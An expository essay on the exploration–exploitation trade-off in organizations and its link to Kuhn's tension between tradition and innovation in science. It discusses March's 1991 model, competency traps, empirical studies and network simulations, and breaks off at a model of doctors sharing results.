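# Exploration and exploitation in organizations, and tradition and innovation in science

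## The trade-off and the two literatures that describe it

The trade-off between exploration and exploitation is the problem of dividing limited effort between using what one already knows and looking for something better. Exploitation means refining and using the methods, skills or theories one already has, while exploration means searching for or trying others. The problem arises whenever someone has to act and learn at the same time. *Understanding the onset of hot streaks across artistic, cultural, and scientific careers* (2021), a study of bursts of success in people's working lives, lists computer science, psychology, neuroscience and organization theory among the fields that work on it.

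A group of ten chemists might make a compound by a route that is slow and wastes half of the starting material, but yields enough each month for the people who need it. One of the ten has read about another route that might do twice as well, but nobody has tried it on this compound. The group has to decide how many of the ten should move to the new route. If nobody moves, the group keeps its output but never finds out whether the new route is better. Moving all ten stops output and leaves the group with nothing if the new route fails. Two people may be too few to get an unfamiliar route running, in which case their failure is poor evidence about the route. The decision also depends on facts outside chemistry, such as how many more years anyone will want the compound, or whether a rival laboratory is about to try the new route and publish the result.

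Two literatures deal with decisions of this kind, one from the study of organizations and the other from the history of science. For a long time they had little to do with each other.

### March's two lists

James March studied how organizations make decisions. According to the podcast Talking About Organizations, he, Richard Cyert and Herbert Simon made up the "Carnegie School", which built a theory of the firm from sociology and psychology as well as economics. In February 1991 March, who had taught at Stanford since 1970, published *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* in the journal *Organization Science*. On the first page he lists search, variation, risk taking, experimentation, play, flexibility, discovery and innovation under exploration, and refinement, choice, production, efficiency, selection, implementation and execution under exploitation.

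The lists are loose, since play and risk taking are quite different and exploration requires choice as much as exploitation does. March is more exact near the end of the paper, where he describes exploitation as the refinement and extension of existing "competences, technologies, and paradigms" and exploration as experimentation with new alternatives.

March acknowledged that others had already studied the problem. Economists had written about rational search among investments with unknown returns. Psychologists and students of the firm had proposed that people look for alternatives only when the best option they know of falls short of some target. Evolutionary theorists had argued that a population needs variation to produce new forms and selection to remove the bad ones. March applied these ideas to organizations, where exploration and exploitation are both essential and draw on the same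 scarce resources. An organization that only explores spends resources on experiments but gets few of the benefits, because it has many half-developed ideas and no particular skill at any of them. If it only exploits, it is likely to settle into a stable but second-rate practice, because each small change makes things worse and the better practice is too different to be found through small changes.

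Often nobody makes the choice openly. March distinguished explicit choices, such as a decision about where to invest, from implicit ones in how an organization sets targets, hands out rewards or uses its spare resources. If the chemists earn a bonus for each month's output, the bonus may well affect how many of them try the new route, even if nobody explicitly decides that number. The problem also arises at several levels at once, for the individual, the organization and the wider society, and a balance that suits one level may not suit another. March also argued that learning itself pushes organizations toward exploitation, and he built a small simulation of how that can happen.

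March's 1991 paper became one of the standard references of management research. In *Revisiting James March (1991)*, Wilden, Hohberger and colleagues (2018) gathered 3,949 journal articles that cited it between 1991 and 2016. They counted how often the terms from March's two lists appeared in the 1,587 abstracts that used the words "exploration" or "exploitation". Terms from the exploration list made up 73% of the total. "Innovation" was by far the most common of them, while "play", "discovery" and "experimentation" rarely appeared. The researchers also found that most of the later work is about explaining innovation and firms' performance, whereas March wrote about how organizations and their members learn from one another. The idea now attributed to March is thus much narrower than the one he described. This matters for any comparison with science because Thomas Kuhn also used the word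 "innovation", in contrast to "tradition", and readers could wrongly assume that he and March meant the same thing by it.

### The bandit problem

Mathematicians study a simplified form of the trade-off called the bandit problem, after "one-armed bandit", an old name for a slot machine. A gambler faces a row of machines that pay out at different rates. The gambler does not know the rates and can learn about a machine only by playing it. Each play wins or loses money now and also yields information that may improve later plays. The problem is to choose plays that maximize total winnings over the session.

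Suppose one machine has paid out six times in ten and the gambler has never tried the one beside it. With one play left, the gambler will have no chance to use anything learned from it, so all that matters is which machine looks better now. With a thousand plays left, the gambler loses little by trying the unknown machine a few times, and if it turns out to be better, the gain lasts for the rest of the night. The horizon is the number of further choices, or the length of time, over which someone can still use what they learn. For the chemists, it is the number of years they will go on making the compound.

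March described the bandit problem in 1991 without using its name, and listed three things that make it harder in practice: new options may appear, the odds may shift, and the payoff from an option may depend on what other people choose. The standard problem also assumes that a machine stays the same however often the gambler plays it, whereas chemists get better at the route they use. The bandit problem therefore captures the value of information cleanly but leaves out the growth of skill, on which much of March's argument rests.

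### Kuhn at the Utah conference

In 1959 the University of Utah invited Thomas Kuhn to a conference on how to identify creative scientific talent. Kuhn was a physicist who had become a historian of science, and three years later he would publish *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, the book that made him famous. The Soviet Union had recently launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, and the United States had responded by greatly increasing federal funding for science education. The conference was one of many attempts to find out where good scientists come from, as the historian of science Mary Jo Nye recounts in *Kuhnian and Post-Kuhnian Views on How Science Evolves* (2016). Most participants believed that a creative scientist sets aside prejudice and practices "divergent thinking", which means exploring several directions and considering unlikely possibilities. Its opposite,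 convergent thinking, closes in on the one right answer.

Time's *Digging the Divergent* reports on a gathering, probably the same one, of 26 psychologists, educators, industrialists and military men at Alta, Utah, sponsored by the National Science Foundation. Jacob Getzels, a psychologist at the University of Chicago, told them that more than 70% of the most creative pupils are never recognized, a figure the magazine called a "guesstimate". Getzels and a colleague, Philip Jackson, had compared "creative" high school students with "high-IQ" ones, and they thought it a tragedy that American schools try to turn divergent students into convergent ones.

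Kuhn's talk, "The Essential Tension: Tradition and Innovation in Scientific Research", accepted that science needs divergent thinkers but argued that it needs convergent thinking just as much. He told the conference that almost no research, even by the greatest scientists, is "designed to be revolutionary", and that ordinary research is "a highly convergent activity" based on a consensus scientists absorbed as students. The talk later became a chapter of *The Essential Tension*, the 1977 collection of Kuhn's essays named after it.

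Kuhn uses "tradition" to mean the shared theory, techniques and model solutions that a scientific field trains its members to use. In his 1962 book, he called much the same thing a "paradigm". Normal research solves puzzles within a tradition without questioning it. Most scientists spend nearly all of their careers on this kind of work. A scientific revolution replaces one tradition with another after results that the old one cannot accommodate have piled up. Kuhn's examples include the Copernican revolution in astronomy and the quantum revolution in physics.

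Historians have since doubted that revolutions are as abrupt as Kuhn described. Nye reports that historians who re-examined the chemical revolution of Lavoisier's time found a long century of small changes, in which chemists kept using old practices alongside new ones. In the twentieth century, chemists had two rival theories of the chemical bond, with different premises and tools, that turned out to complement each other. Historians have kept more of Kuhn's account of tradition than of his account of sudden breaks. If these historians are right, leaving a tradition is a matter of degree, and Kuhn's scientists look more like the ten chemists, who can send two to the new route and keep eight on the old.

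### How the two ideas came together

March's 1991 paper does not cite Kuhn, although it uses the word "paradigms", which Kuhn popularized. The closest link between the two is Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who also wrote about the nature of scientific knowledge. March quotes Polanyi's remark that he would never have conceived one of his theories had he been more familiar with the physics of the day, because his ignorance protected him from objections that were powerful but false. Kuhn drew on Polanyi for the importance of apprenticeship, through which a young scientist picks up working knowledge that nobody can fully write down. Polanyi himself saw value in both ignorance and training, and the article March quotes has a subtitle about the uses and dangers of authority in science.

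March later studied researchers themselves. In *Parochialism in the Evolution of a Research Community*, March (2005) looked at the scholars who study organizations, a community split by language, nation and region. He argued that these splits make it easier for deviant ideas to survive against the dominant groups, provided that some links between the fragments remain. This time the bibliography includes Kuhn's 1962 book, along with March's own 1991 paper.

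Most of the people who connected the two ideas study science. Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans (2013), in *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies*, examined how biomedical chemists choose their problems and found that risky choices are rare and, on average, better cited. In their introduction, they set Kuhn's tradition and innovation beside similar pairs: "succession" and "subversion" from the sociology of science, "conformity" and "dissent" from the philosophy of science, and "exploitation" and "exploration" from the study of innovation. They note the resemblance in a single sentence and do not argue for it. The philosopher Rogier De Langhe built the connection into a model. In *A Unified Model of the Division of Cognitive Labor* (2014), exploitation is scientific labor that goes to an existing theory, and exploration is labor that goes to a new one. A year later, De Langhe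 and Rubbens combined Kuhn's phrase with March's pair in a chapter title, "The Essential Tension Between Exploration and Exploitation in Science".

By then, equating the two was becoming routine. *Explore with caution* (Aleta, Meloni and colleagues, 2019), a study of physicists' careers, opens by describing Kuhn's tension as one between a desire to explore promising new areas and a need to capitalize on past work. *Unpacking the Essential Tension of Knowledge Recombination* (2023) treats it as a trade-off between productive tradition and risky innovation. It takes its notion of innovation from the economist Joseph Schumpeter, who is also the first author March cites in his 1991 paper.

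These works define exploration differently. For Aleta and colleagues, a physicist explores by publishing under subject codes absent from that physicist's first year of papers, so the work has to be new to the person. Foster and colleagues look for links between chemicals that no earlier article in their database had made, so the work has to be new to the literature. In De Langhe's model, a scientist explores by founding a theory that nobody else holds yet. Someone who leaves nuclear physics for astrophysics explores in the first sense but perhaps in neither of the others, and may have done only normal research by Kuhn's definition. The same may be true of a chemist who reports a new pair of compounds every year using accepted methods. We can learn a good deal from such counts about how adventurous scientists are in choosing topics, but they bear only indirectly on Kuhn's tension between commitment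 to a tradition and readiness to give it up.

There are deeper reasons to be cautious about equating March's trade-off with Kuhn's. In March's account the two activities compete: a chemist who moves to the new route stops working on the old one, and in principle somebody is in charge of the split. Nobody is in charge of a scientific field. Kuhn also wanted the same scientist to be both "traditionalist" and "iconoclast", and he thought that devoted work inside a tradition eventually exposes its faults. If so, effort that goes into the tradition is not simply taken away from innovation, and a field might get more innovation by insisting on tradition. *A Unified Model of the Division of Cognitive Labor* is an attempt to combine these ideas. In the model, old and new theories draw on the same pool of labor, as in March's account, but the more work scientists put into a theory, the less there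 is left to gain from it, so exploitation eventually drives them to explore. Whether that reconciles March with Kuhn or only borrows the vocabulary of both depends on whether they describe one trade-off in two settings or two problems that sound alike, a question that the shared terms tend to obscure.

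## Why organizations drift toward what they already do well

March argues that learning pushes organizations toward exploitation whenever people repeat what has worked, even if managers are neither lazy nor foolish.

The returns to exploration are less certain than the returns to exploitation, come later, and tend to occur further from the people who did the work. A company that improves a product it already sells will usually know within months whether the change helped, and the engineers responsible will hear about it. Basic research may yield nothing, or it may take ten years to yield something that helps a different division or even another organization. Levinthal and March (1993), in *The Myopia of Learning*, pointed out that successful discoveries spread, while the cost of the search stays with whoever funded it. Each organization is therefore often better off waiting to copy others,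 but if they all wait, there will be no discoveries to copy.

These differences matter because organizations learn from experience and do more of whatever seems to have worked. Quick, clear results are easier to learn from than slow, uncertain ones, so people improve at exploitation faster than at exploration and see more reason to continue it. Experience can also mislead people when success is very rare. Levinthal and March observed that most scientists never make a major discovery, and so probably come to underestimate their chances of making one. Manager turnover adds to the problem because a manager who expects to leave in two years has little reason to care about results that will take five.

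How well an organization does at something depends on how good its method could be and how skilled it is at using that method. Practice raises skill, skill raises the reward from using the method, and the reward encourages more practice. Levinthal and March give the example of Ford, which drove down the cost of making the Model T and then found the change to the Model A so hard that it had to shut its factory for a considerable time.

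The loop does no harm if the organization happens to practice the best method. *Organizational Learning* (Levitt and March, 1988) calls the harmful case a "competency trap." Good results with an inferior procedure lead the organization to practice it more, so it never gets enough experience with the superior procedure to make switching worthwhile. Economists had argued that established firms neglect new things because they do not want to make their own products obsolete. The competency trap does not depend on that motive, so a laboratory or school with no product to protect could fall into it just as well.

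### How a skilled group can keep the worse method

Some invented numbers for the ten chemists in the earlier example illustrate the trap. With perfect skill, a chemist would make 10 grams a month by the old route and 20 grams by the new one. Actual output is that potential multiplied by the chemist's skill. The chemists each have 80% skill at the old route, so each makes 8 grams a month. Each would start the new route at 20% skill and make 4 grams. Each month of work on a route adds 5 percentage points of skill at that route, up to 100%.

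| Month | Old route, grams per chemist | New route, grams per chemist | Total gain or loss from switching so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 4 | −4 |
| 3 | 9 | 6 | −10.5 |
| 5 | 10 | 8 | −15 |
| 7 | 10 | 10 | −16 |
| 9 | 10 | 12 | −13 |
| 13 | 10 | 16 | +5 |
| 17 | 10 | 20 | +39 |

A chemist who switches makes less each month for six months, matches the old monthly output in the seventh, and does not make up the lost output until the end of the thirteenth. After two years, each chemist who switched has made 109 grams more than they would have without switching.

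Suppose the group tries the new route for three months and then compares results. The new route is giving 6 grams, when the old one would have given 9 by now, so the group goes back to the old route. Over the following months, its skill at the old route reaches 100%. Because of that practice, another trial with beginners would reduce output in the first month by 6 grams per chemist instead of 4, although the new route is exactly as good as it was before.

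The group also does not know the new route's potential, although the table shows it. In the first month the group sees only a yield of 4 grams, which could come from a route with a potential of 20 at 20% skill or one with a potential of 5 at 80% skill. The chemists cannot tell from early results alone whether the route is poor or they lack the skill to run it well.

According to Levitt and March, the danger depends on how much better the new method is and on how fast people learn. If the new route had a potential of 50 grams, even a beginner would make 10 grams in the first month, and the group would switch at once. If skill at the new route grew by 20 points a month, it would overtake the old one in the third month. Choosing between routes quickly makes the trap more likely, since a group will reject the new route if it judges after one month but keep it if it waits eight. The trap is most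 dangerous when the better method is only moderately better and takes a long time to master. Levitt and March give the standard typewriter keyboard and the gasoline engine as examples, but it is hard to be sure of either because nobody knows how well the rivals would have done with as many years of practice.

Staying with the old route can be the right choice. If the chemists will make the compound for only one more year, switching would leave each of them with one gram less at the end of the year than if they had stayed. March worries about organizations that have time to benefit from a change but learn from early results, which come before the benefit appears.

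### When failure drives the search

Levinthal and March also described the opposite problem, which they called the failure trap. An organization that does badly tries something new, which also fails, so it tries something else. They gave three reasons why this can go on indefinitely. Most new ideas are bad. Even good ones perform poorly until people have practiced them. And organizations lower their targets more slowly than they raise them, so results that would be acceptable for a beginner still count as failure.

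Suppose the chemists set a target of 9 grams a month and give each new route two months to reach it. They make 4 grams in the first month and 5 in the second, then drop the route and start another. After a year they have tried six routes and are not much good at any of them. Even if all six had a potential of 20 grams, each chemist would have made 54 grams in the year, compared with 115 with the old route. Any one of the six would have reached the target in its sixth month if they had kept using it.

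An exceptionally good idea can break this cycle, and so can a rapid fall in targets, which might happen if every organization in the field has had the same failures. Escaping the competency trap instead requires targets to rise quickly or people to receive reports that exaggerate the value of exploration.

Both traps arise because a new method does badly until people have practiced it. An impatient group returns to its old method if that is good enough to meet the target, and otherwise moves on to the next idea. Levinthal and March thought the competency trap was the more common one. They inferred this from the quicker and clearer feedback that exploitation gives, not from a count of organizations. They also drew on studies of risk taking, which found that people are most cautious when they are slightly above their target. People take more risks when they are far above it, and also when they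 are below it, unless their survival is in question. If organizations behave the same way, the drift toward exploitation should be strongest in those doing fairly well.

### What counts as exploration

March counted both using a method and getting better at it as exploitation, so exploitation includes a kind of learning. Research on this learning began with aircraft factories in the 1930s, and Levitt and March reviewed a large body of it. The labor cost of an airframe fell as the total number built went up. If the first one costs C₁, the nth costs about C₁ × n⁻ᵃ, where a is a constant that differs between industries and products. When a is 0.32, for example, every doubling of the total cuts the cost by about a fifth. A factory that only exploits can therefore learn a great deal. The competency trap depends on this learning, because without it the old method would never pull ahead.

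Exploitation, like exploration, can therefore involve learning. March's definition of exploitation still groups very different activities together. In *How exploitation impedes and impels exploration*, Piao and Zajac (2016) distinguished repetitive exploitation, or doing the same thing again, from incremental exploitation, or improving it. They argued that repetition can hold exploration back, while improvement can encourage it. If so, March's conclusion applies better to a company that makes the same product over and over than to one that keeps redesigning it.

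A second dispute is over whether exploration means trying something new to the organization or new to everyone. Suppose a hospital adopts a record system that other hospitals have used for ten years. In the feedback argument this is exploration, because the staff will be slow and make mistakes at first, however skilled people elsewhere may be. But the hospital can find out in advance how good the system is, so it runs much less risk than the first user did of choosing a bad one. Levinthal and March described organizations that copy as exploiting the explorations of others, so in their usage the hospital is exploiting, even though its staff have to learn something unfamiliar.

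In *Doing Versus Seeing*, Adner and Levinthal (2008) argued that all work is exploitation to the person doing it. The manufacturer 3M, for example, was known for letting its scientists spend 15% of their time on projects they chose. The scientists were trying to solve particular problems rather than searching at random, but the company did not have to care about those problems. According to Adner and Levinthal, observers call work "exploration" when it aims at a goal the organization does not yet recognize.

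One example comes from the disk-drive industry. Established manufacturers had already developed smaller drives, but they judged drives by capacity and speed, so they missed the value of drives that were easy to carry and used little power. The competency trap does not explain this case well, because the manufacturers had the new technology and undervalued it. If this is common, running more experiments will not help much as long as the same few executives judge them all by the same standard. People inside companies sometimes get around this by disguising their projects. A team at Intel that wanted to build a new type of processor justified the project as an add-on for the existing type.

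Under Adner and Levinthal's definition, however, a drug company that stakes everything on an untested kind of chemistry to treat a disease it already works on would be exploiting, because its goal is an accepted one. That seems wrong, since the project has all the features that make exploration vulnerable in March's account: the returns are uncertain and distant, and nobody has the skill yet. It is probably better to keep March's definition and treat the choice of standard as another reason organizations neglect new methods.

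### One scale or two

If exploration and exploitation always compete for the same resources, they are two ends of one scale. Some researchers instead treat them as separate quantities, each of which can be high or low regardless of the other. In *The Interplay Between Exploration and Exploitation*, Gupta, Smith and Shalley (2006) listed the choice between these views among the questions still unsettled fifteen years after March's paper.

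Whether exploration and exploitation compete for resources depends partly on which resources one counts. Ten chemists have fixed working hours, so an hour spent on the old route is an hour not spent on the new one. But a company can hire more chemists, and knowledge does not run out when people use it. A technique for measuring purity that the group perfects on the old route can also be used on the new one. In *Back to the basics*, Chanda and McKelvey (2020) used March's model to argue that both views are acceptable, each under its own assumptions.

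The meaning of "balance" depends heavily on whether exploration and exploitation are treated as two ends of a single scale or as separate quantities. Suppose one company has 10 researchers, with 5 refining existing products and 5 looking for new ones, and another has 120, with 80 refining and 40 looking. On a single scale, the first company is perfectly balanced and the second leans toward exploitation. If the two activities are measured separately, the second company scores far higher because it does much more of both. Two studies could therefore both report that balance improves profits, even though one measured how even the split was and the other measured whether both activities were high. The second kind of study also has to separate the effect of balance from the advantages of being large or rich.

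Even if exploration and exploitation are opposite ends of a single scale, the midpoint is not necessarily best. Levinthal and March said only that survival requires some of both and that the best mix is hard to specify. Gupta and colleagues asked whether every organization needs a balance or some can specialize. A laboratory that only explores might do well for a long time if other organizations pay for what it finds.

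Some researchers have dropped the single scale. Katila and Ahuja (2002), in *Something old, something new*, measured both how deeply a firm reuses its existing knowledge and how widely it searches for new knowledge. They expected more reuse to bring more new products up to a point, and fewer after that. They could not have tested the effect of reuse separately on a single scale, because any increase in reuse would count as a decrease in search.

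Lavie, Kang and Rosenkopf (2011), in *Balance Within and Across Domains*, offered a way to keep parts of both views. They studied alliances between firms and argued that exploration and exploitation conflict when a firm tries to balance them within one area of its work, which they call a domain. Separating the activities into different units, or alternating between them over time, still leaves the firm with hard choices about resources and with routines that clash. They proposed that a firm may do better to explore in one domain while it exploits in another. A company could start an unfamiliar kind of project with a partner it knows well. Each domain then heavily favors one activity, and the balance exists only across the company as a whole. A researcher who looked at a single domain might wrongly conclude that the company had no balance.

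### Process management in paint and photography

In their field study *Process Management and Technological Innovation* (2002), Mary Benner and Michael Tushman show what crowding out can look like in practice. They studied process management, a family of programs that companies use to make their work more efficient and consistent. One is ISO 9000, which the International Organization for Standardization started in 1987. To be certified, a company has to document its processes and show an outside auditor that it follows them. Benner and Tushman expected such programs to favor small improvements over exploratory innovation, because they reduce variation in how people work and influence which innovations a company selects.

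The study covered paint and photography companies from 1980 to 1999. Knowledge at Wharton, the magazine of Benner's business school, reports that Benner and Tushman chose these industries because they differed so much. Digital technology was replacing chemical film in photography, while paint companies were mostly trying to cut costs and reduce the solvents in their products. The researchers counted each company's ISO 9000 certificates and patents. They also measured how much each company's patents built on knowledge it had used in earlier ones. A patent that used no such knowledge counted as entirely new to the firm.

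In photography, companies with more certificates went on to produce significantly fewer patents based entirely on knowledge that was new to them. The pattern was the same but weaker in paint. In photography, patents that drew up to nearly 40% of their knowledge from the company's past also became less common, while those that drew 80% or more from it became more common. The programs thus seem to have discouraged even work that built partly on what the company knew.

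The dispute over scales affects how to interpret this result. In photography, the number of entirely new patents fell, which is better evidence that exploitation displaced exploration than a rise in the share of familiar patents alone. That share could have risen because companies added small improvements while exploring as much as before.

This is still an association, because companies chose when to seek certificates. A film company under pressure from digital rivals might have decided to cut costs, and then both sought certification and dropped its riskier research. Following companies over many years helps to rule out permanent differences between them as the explanation, but it does not fully rule out such a change of strategy. The study also measured what was new to each company, so it is better evidence about the competency trap than about whether the world lost important inventions.

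Benner's explanation of the result is close to March's. She told Knowledge at Wharton that managers will choose a short-term goal they can measure over something new and distant. Measurement can even distort efforts to encourage innovation. A company that tries to improve its patenting process may judge its success by the number of patents, because counting them is easier than judging how original they are. It may then get more patents, but less important ones. Benner wanted companies to keep process management, but only outside the parts of the business whose job is to find new things.

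Benner and Tushman speculated that the same habits might help explain why Kodak and Polaroid were slow to respond to digital photography. Benner's later study, *Dynamic or static capabilities*, examined this more directly by tracking the products that photography companies introduced during a decade of the shift from film to digital. Companies that made more use of process management responded less to the new technology. The effect differed between established film companies and firms that had entered from other industries, as one would expect if how much a routine hinders a company depends on how much old skill the company has built around it.

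## March's simulation of an organization that learns too fast

In his 1991 paper, March described another way for an organization to stop exploring, which, unlike the competency trap, doesn't depend on practice. If its members quickly come to share the same beliefs, the organization loses the disagreements it could have learned from. March demonstrated this with a computer simulation.

### How the model works

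Reality in the model consists of 30 yes-or-no questions, each with a true answer of 1 or −1 chosen at random. The organization has 50 members, and each starts with a random belief on every question, either 1, −1, or 0 for no opinion. The organization also has an organizational code, the official beliefs that a real organization might write into its manuals and teach to recruits. The code starts at 0 on every question.

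Members and the code then learn from each other in each period. Wherever the code contains a belief that a member does not share, the member adopts it with probability p1, the socialization rate. At the same time, the code may adopt the majority view on each question among the members whose beliefs are more accurate than the code's. If the members of this group who disagree with the code outnumber those who agree with it by k, the code stays as it is with probability (1 − p2)ᵏ, where p2 is the code's learning rate. A change is therefore more likely when k or p2 is larger. When p2 is 0.5, a margin of one changes the code half the time, and a margin of four changes it 94% of the time.

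March scored knowledge by comparing beliefs with reality. Rodan explains the scoring in *Exploration and Exploitation Revisited* (2005), which builds on March's original program. A right belief counts as 1, a wrong one as −1 and no opinion as 0, and the score is the average over all the questions. Guessing gives a score of about 0, while someone who is right on 27 of 30 questions and wrong on the other 3 scores 0.8.

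Suppose the ten chemists disagree about whether heating the mixture improves the yield, which it does. Five of them know more than the code overall. In the first period, three of these five believe that heating does not help and two believe that it does, so the code adopts the wrong answer. None of the other five chemists believes that heating helps.

In the second period, the two members who are right may adopt the code's mistaken belief. If p1 is 0.9, there is an 81% chance that both do. If both do, nobody holds the right answer, and because the model gives members no other source of beliefs, the group will be wrong about heating forever. If p1 is 0.1, there is an 81% chance that both keep their correct belief.

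By the third period, the code has improved on other questions, and only these two chemists are still right on more questions than the code is. If both still believe in heating, they make up a majority of two. With p2 at 0.5, the code then has a 75% chance of switching to the right answer, after which the rest of the group can learn it from the code.

The organization learns even though nobody in the model ever checks a belief against the world. In March's words, "Neither the individuals nor the organizations experience reality." Reality affects learning only by determining which members the code learns from. With March's settings, about 23 of the 50 members score above the code at the start. A typical one of them is right on 12 questions, wrong on 8 and has no opinion on 10. Each has only a small advantage, but the majority view of 23 such people is right about four times in five. Rodan considers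 it one of the paper's most important and least noticed results that people who could learn nothing alone can learn a good deal as an organized group.

### Slow members and a quick code

March ran the simulation 80 times at each setting. With a fixed membership and an unchanging reality, the members and the code always ended up with identical beliefs, some of them false, and after that nothing changed. Faster learning made them converge sooner. Final knowledge was by far the highest when the code learned quickly from the members (high p2) and the members learned slowly from the code (low p1). This result conflicts with Kuhn's case for thorough training in a tradition.

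A member who copies the code usually gains from it, because the code is more accurate than the average member. But the code can improve only by learning from people who disagree with it, and each time a member copies it, one disagreement disappears. Raising p2, the rate at which the code learns from members, helped only when members learned slowly. When they learned fast, the organization ended up knowing more if the code learned slowly too. This is probably because a fast-learning code picks up beliefs early from people who are only slightly better informed than average, and fast learners adopt its mistakes before anyone can correct them.

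Learning too fast does real but limited harm in March's model. The final scores on his chart all lie between 0.7 and 1, and an organization that scores 0.7 is still right about 25 or 26 of the 30 questions. An organization that learns too fast gets most things right, but then has no way to find its remaining mistakes.

March also simulated organizations that mixed slow learners, with a p1 of 0.1, and fast learners, with a p1 of 0.9. An organization with equal numbers of each, and so an average rate of 0.5, ended up knowing more than one in which every member learned at 0.5. The same was true at the other averages he tried. A few people who keep unusual beliefs for a long time seem to improve the code more than many people who keep them briefly.

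When March compared the two groups after 20 periods, before everyone had come to agree, the fast learners knew more. They also benefited from having slow learners around, who gained nothing from them in return. Anyone free to choose would therefore learn fast, and the organization would end up with too few slow learners. Organizations that wait to copy one another's discoveries face the same problem. In the model, the slow learners eventually catch up, but a real employee who disagrees with the manual for years may lose the job before then.

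### Newcomers and a changing world

Hiring can also maintain differences in belief among members. In further runs, each member had some chance of leaving in each period and being replaced by a recruit with random beliefs. Because their beliefs are random, recruits know less on average than the people they replace, so turnover lowers the members' average knowledge. Yet when members learned fast, moderate turnover improved the code. Most of what veterans know is already in the code, whereas a recruit occasionally brings a correct belief that the code lacks. When members learned slowly, turnover only did harm, because the organization already had enough variety and people left before they had learned much.

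Turnover mattered most when reality changed. March gave each true answer a 2% chance of reversing in every period, with p1 and p2 both at 0.5. Without turnover, the code's score rose at first, then fell to 0 and hovered there. Once the members and the code held the same beliefs, those beliefs stopped changing while the true answers kept reversing. At that rate, a fixed set of beliefs loses half its score every 17 periods. When newcomers replaced a tenth of the members in each period, the code stayed moderately accurate throughout. The case for variety is therefore much stronger here than in the stable world, where an organization that learned fast missed only a few right answers.

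March noted that this depends on whom the organization hires. His simulated recruits had random beliefs, and he warned that recruits who already agreed with the code would do much less good. He also saw a conflict of interest. An individual does best with a permanent job in an organization where other people come and go, so March expected members to seek tenure for themselves and restrict it for others.

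### Reruns and additions

The general patterns in March's results are safer to rely on than the exact numbers. Chanda and Miller (2019), in *Replicating agent-based models*, rebuilt the simulation independently and found disparities between March's description and the program that produced his results. March's article also defines knowledge as the proportion of reality that someone represents correctly. By that definition, a person who answered every question at random would score about 0.5, yet knowledge falls to 0 in his chart of a changing world, as Rodan's formula implies. Rodan reproduced March's basic results, but with March's own program, so the agreement does not show that the model as published would produce them.

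Rodan's main addition was to let members experiment by replacing a belief with a random one. In a stable world, a little experimentation improved learning, but a lot destroyed knowledge. Rodan also tried allowing experiments only on questions where the code contained no belief, or only on those where the member had none. Neither restriction helped much. When members learned fast in a stable world, the code soon contained beliefs about nearly everything, and only about one in 150 attempted experiments could go ahead. When reality changed, learning lasted only if members could experiment on anything, including questions that everyone considered settled. Rodan suggested that organizations might ask teams to rediscover things they believe they already know.

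The reruns also showed that March's advice to socialize people slowly holds only when turnover is low. In a stable world, the best turnover was about 1% per period, or one departure every two periods in an organization of 50. When turnover was far below that, slow socialization gave better results, as March had found. But when turnover was above 3% in a stable world, or 10% in a changing one, the organizations that socialized people quickly knew more. Fast learning is harmful only if nothing replaces the variety it removes, so an organization with a steady supply of newcomers or experiments probably does best to teach people quickly.

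These results assume that the organization can tell which members know more than the code. When Rodan had it choose them by seniority alone, the organization learned nothing, even in a stable world. This assumption seriously weakens the model as a guide to practice, because the value of an unusual idea may take years to show, and until then its supporters may look no better informed than anyone else.

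### Who learns from whom

The members in March's model influence one another only through the code. In real organizations, people also copy colleagues directly, and who talks to whom affects how quickly everyone comes to agree. In *Balancing Exploration and Exploitation Through Structural Design*, Fang, Lee and Schilling (2010) studied organizations divided into groups that are partly cut off from one another. They found that a moderate number of links between groups gave the best final results, and that this held when they varied the problem's complexity, the rate of change and member turnover.

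An earlier version of the work, *Exploration and Exploitation in Complex Networks* (Fang, Lee and Schilling, 2006), describes the simulation in detail. It has no organizational code. Each member has six contacts, nearly all of them at first in the same group of seven. Members tend to adopt the majority view among contacts who are doing better. The 100 questions come in sets of five, and a member earns points for a set only if all five answers are right. The researchers then redirected some of the links at random to members of other groups.

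Results were best when about a tenth of the links crossed between groups. More links spread good answers faster but also removed differences sooner. When everyone was linked to everyone else, average performance reached only about 37 out of 100. Completely isolated groups stayed near zero. The scoring helps explain this, because a new member has a 1 in 243 chance of getting any given set entirely right, so a group of seven may well start with nothing worth copying.

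Lazer and Friedman, in *The Parable of the Hare and the Tortoise*, found a similar pattern in a model where less successful people imitate more successful ones. On a complex problem, a network that spread information efficiently did better early on but worse in the end. Some experiments with people fit this. Brackbill's dissertation, *The Network Structure of Collective Innovation*, found that less efficient networks did better on complex problems. Shore, Bernstein and Lazer (2015), in *Facts and Figuring*, gave a complex problem to networks of 16 people and found a more mixed effect. In tightly clustered networks, people gathered more diverse information but came up with less diverse theories. A team might therefore do well to collect facts together and interpret them separately, at least for a while.

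These simulations treat learning from colleagues as copying. In *Copy or collaborate?* (2025), people can also work together to find solutions that none of them would have found alone. Sparse networks still did better when people mostly copied, but highly connected networks did better when people mostly collaborated. Groups in well-connected networks could get the benefits of both by collaborating first and copying later. A manager thinking of reducing contact between teams would benefit from first finding out whether the teams mostly copy each other or collaborate.

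### Skill, specialists and direct experience

March's model also leaves out skill. A belief is right or wrong, and practice does not make it more useful, so nobody can fall into a competency trap. No one decides how much to explore either, because exploration is a side effect of learning slowly. The simulation supports March's claim that early agreement stops an organization from learning, but it does not test his claim that quick and certain returns draw organizations toward exploitation.

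Nobody in the model gains by specializing, either. Every member needs an answer to all 30 questions, and in the ideal organization everyone holds the same 30 right beliefs. A chemist cannot become an expert on purification and leave heating to someone else. Differences between members are useful only until the code has absorbed whatever is right in them, whereas in a real laboratory they can be useful permanently, because people divide the work. The model may therefore undervalue variety, and it is of little use for understanding organizations whose members have no need to agree.

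For a comparison with science, the most important omission is that members never test their beliefs. Even Rodan's experimenters change their minds at random and do not look at the result. Scientists run experiments and report what happened, but a model from the philosophy of science suggests that this does not guarantee they will eventually correct a shared mistake.

### Scientists who share fewer results

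Zollman (2007) used a version of the bandit problem that the economists Bala and Goyal had devised for groups. A group of doctors has an old treatment that works 50% of the time and a new one that works 50.1% of the time, but the doctors don't know whether the new one is slightly better or slightly worse. In each round, every doctor gives 1,000 patients whichever treatment seems better, then updates this opinion using their own results and those of certain colleagues. Only using the new treatment produces evidence about it, so if all the doctors give it up, the group is stuck with the old one.

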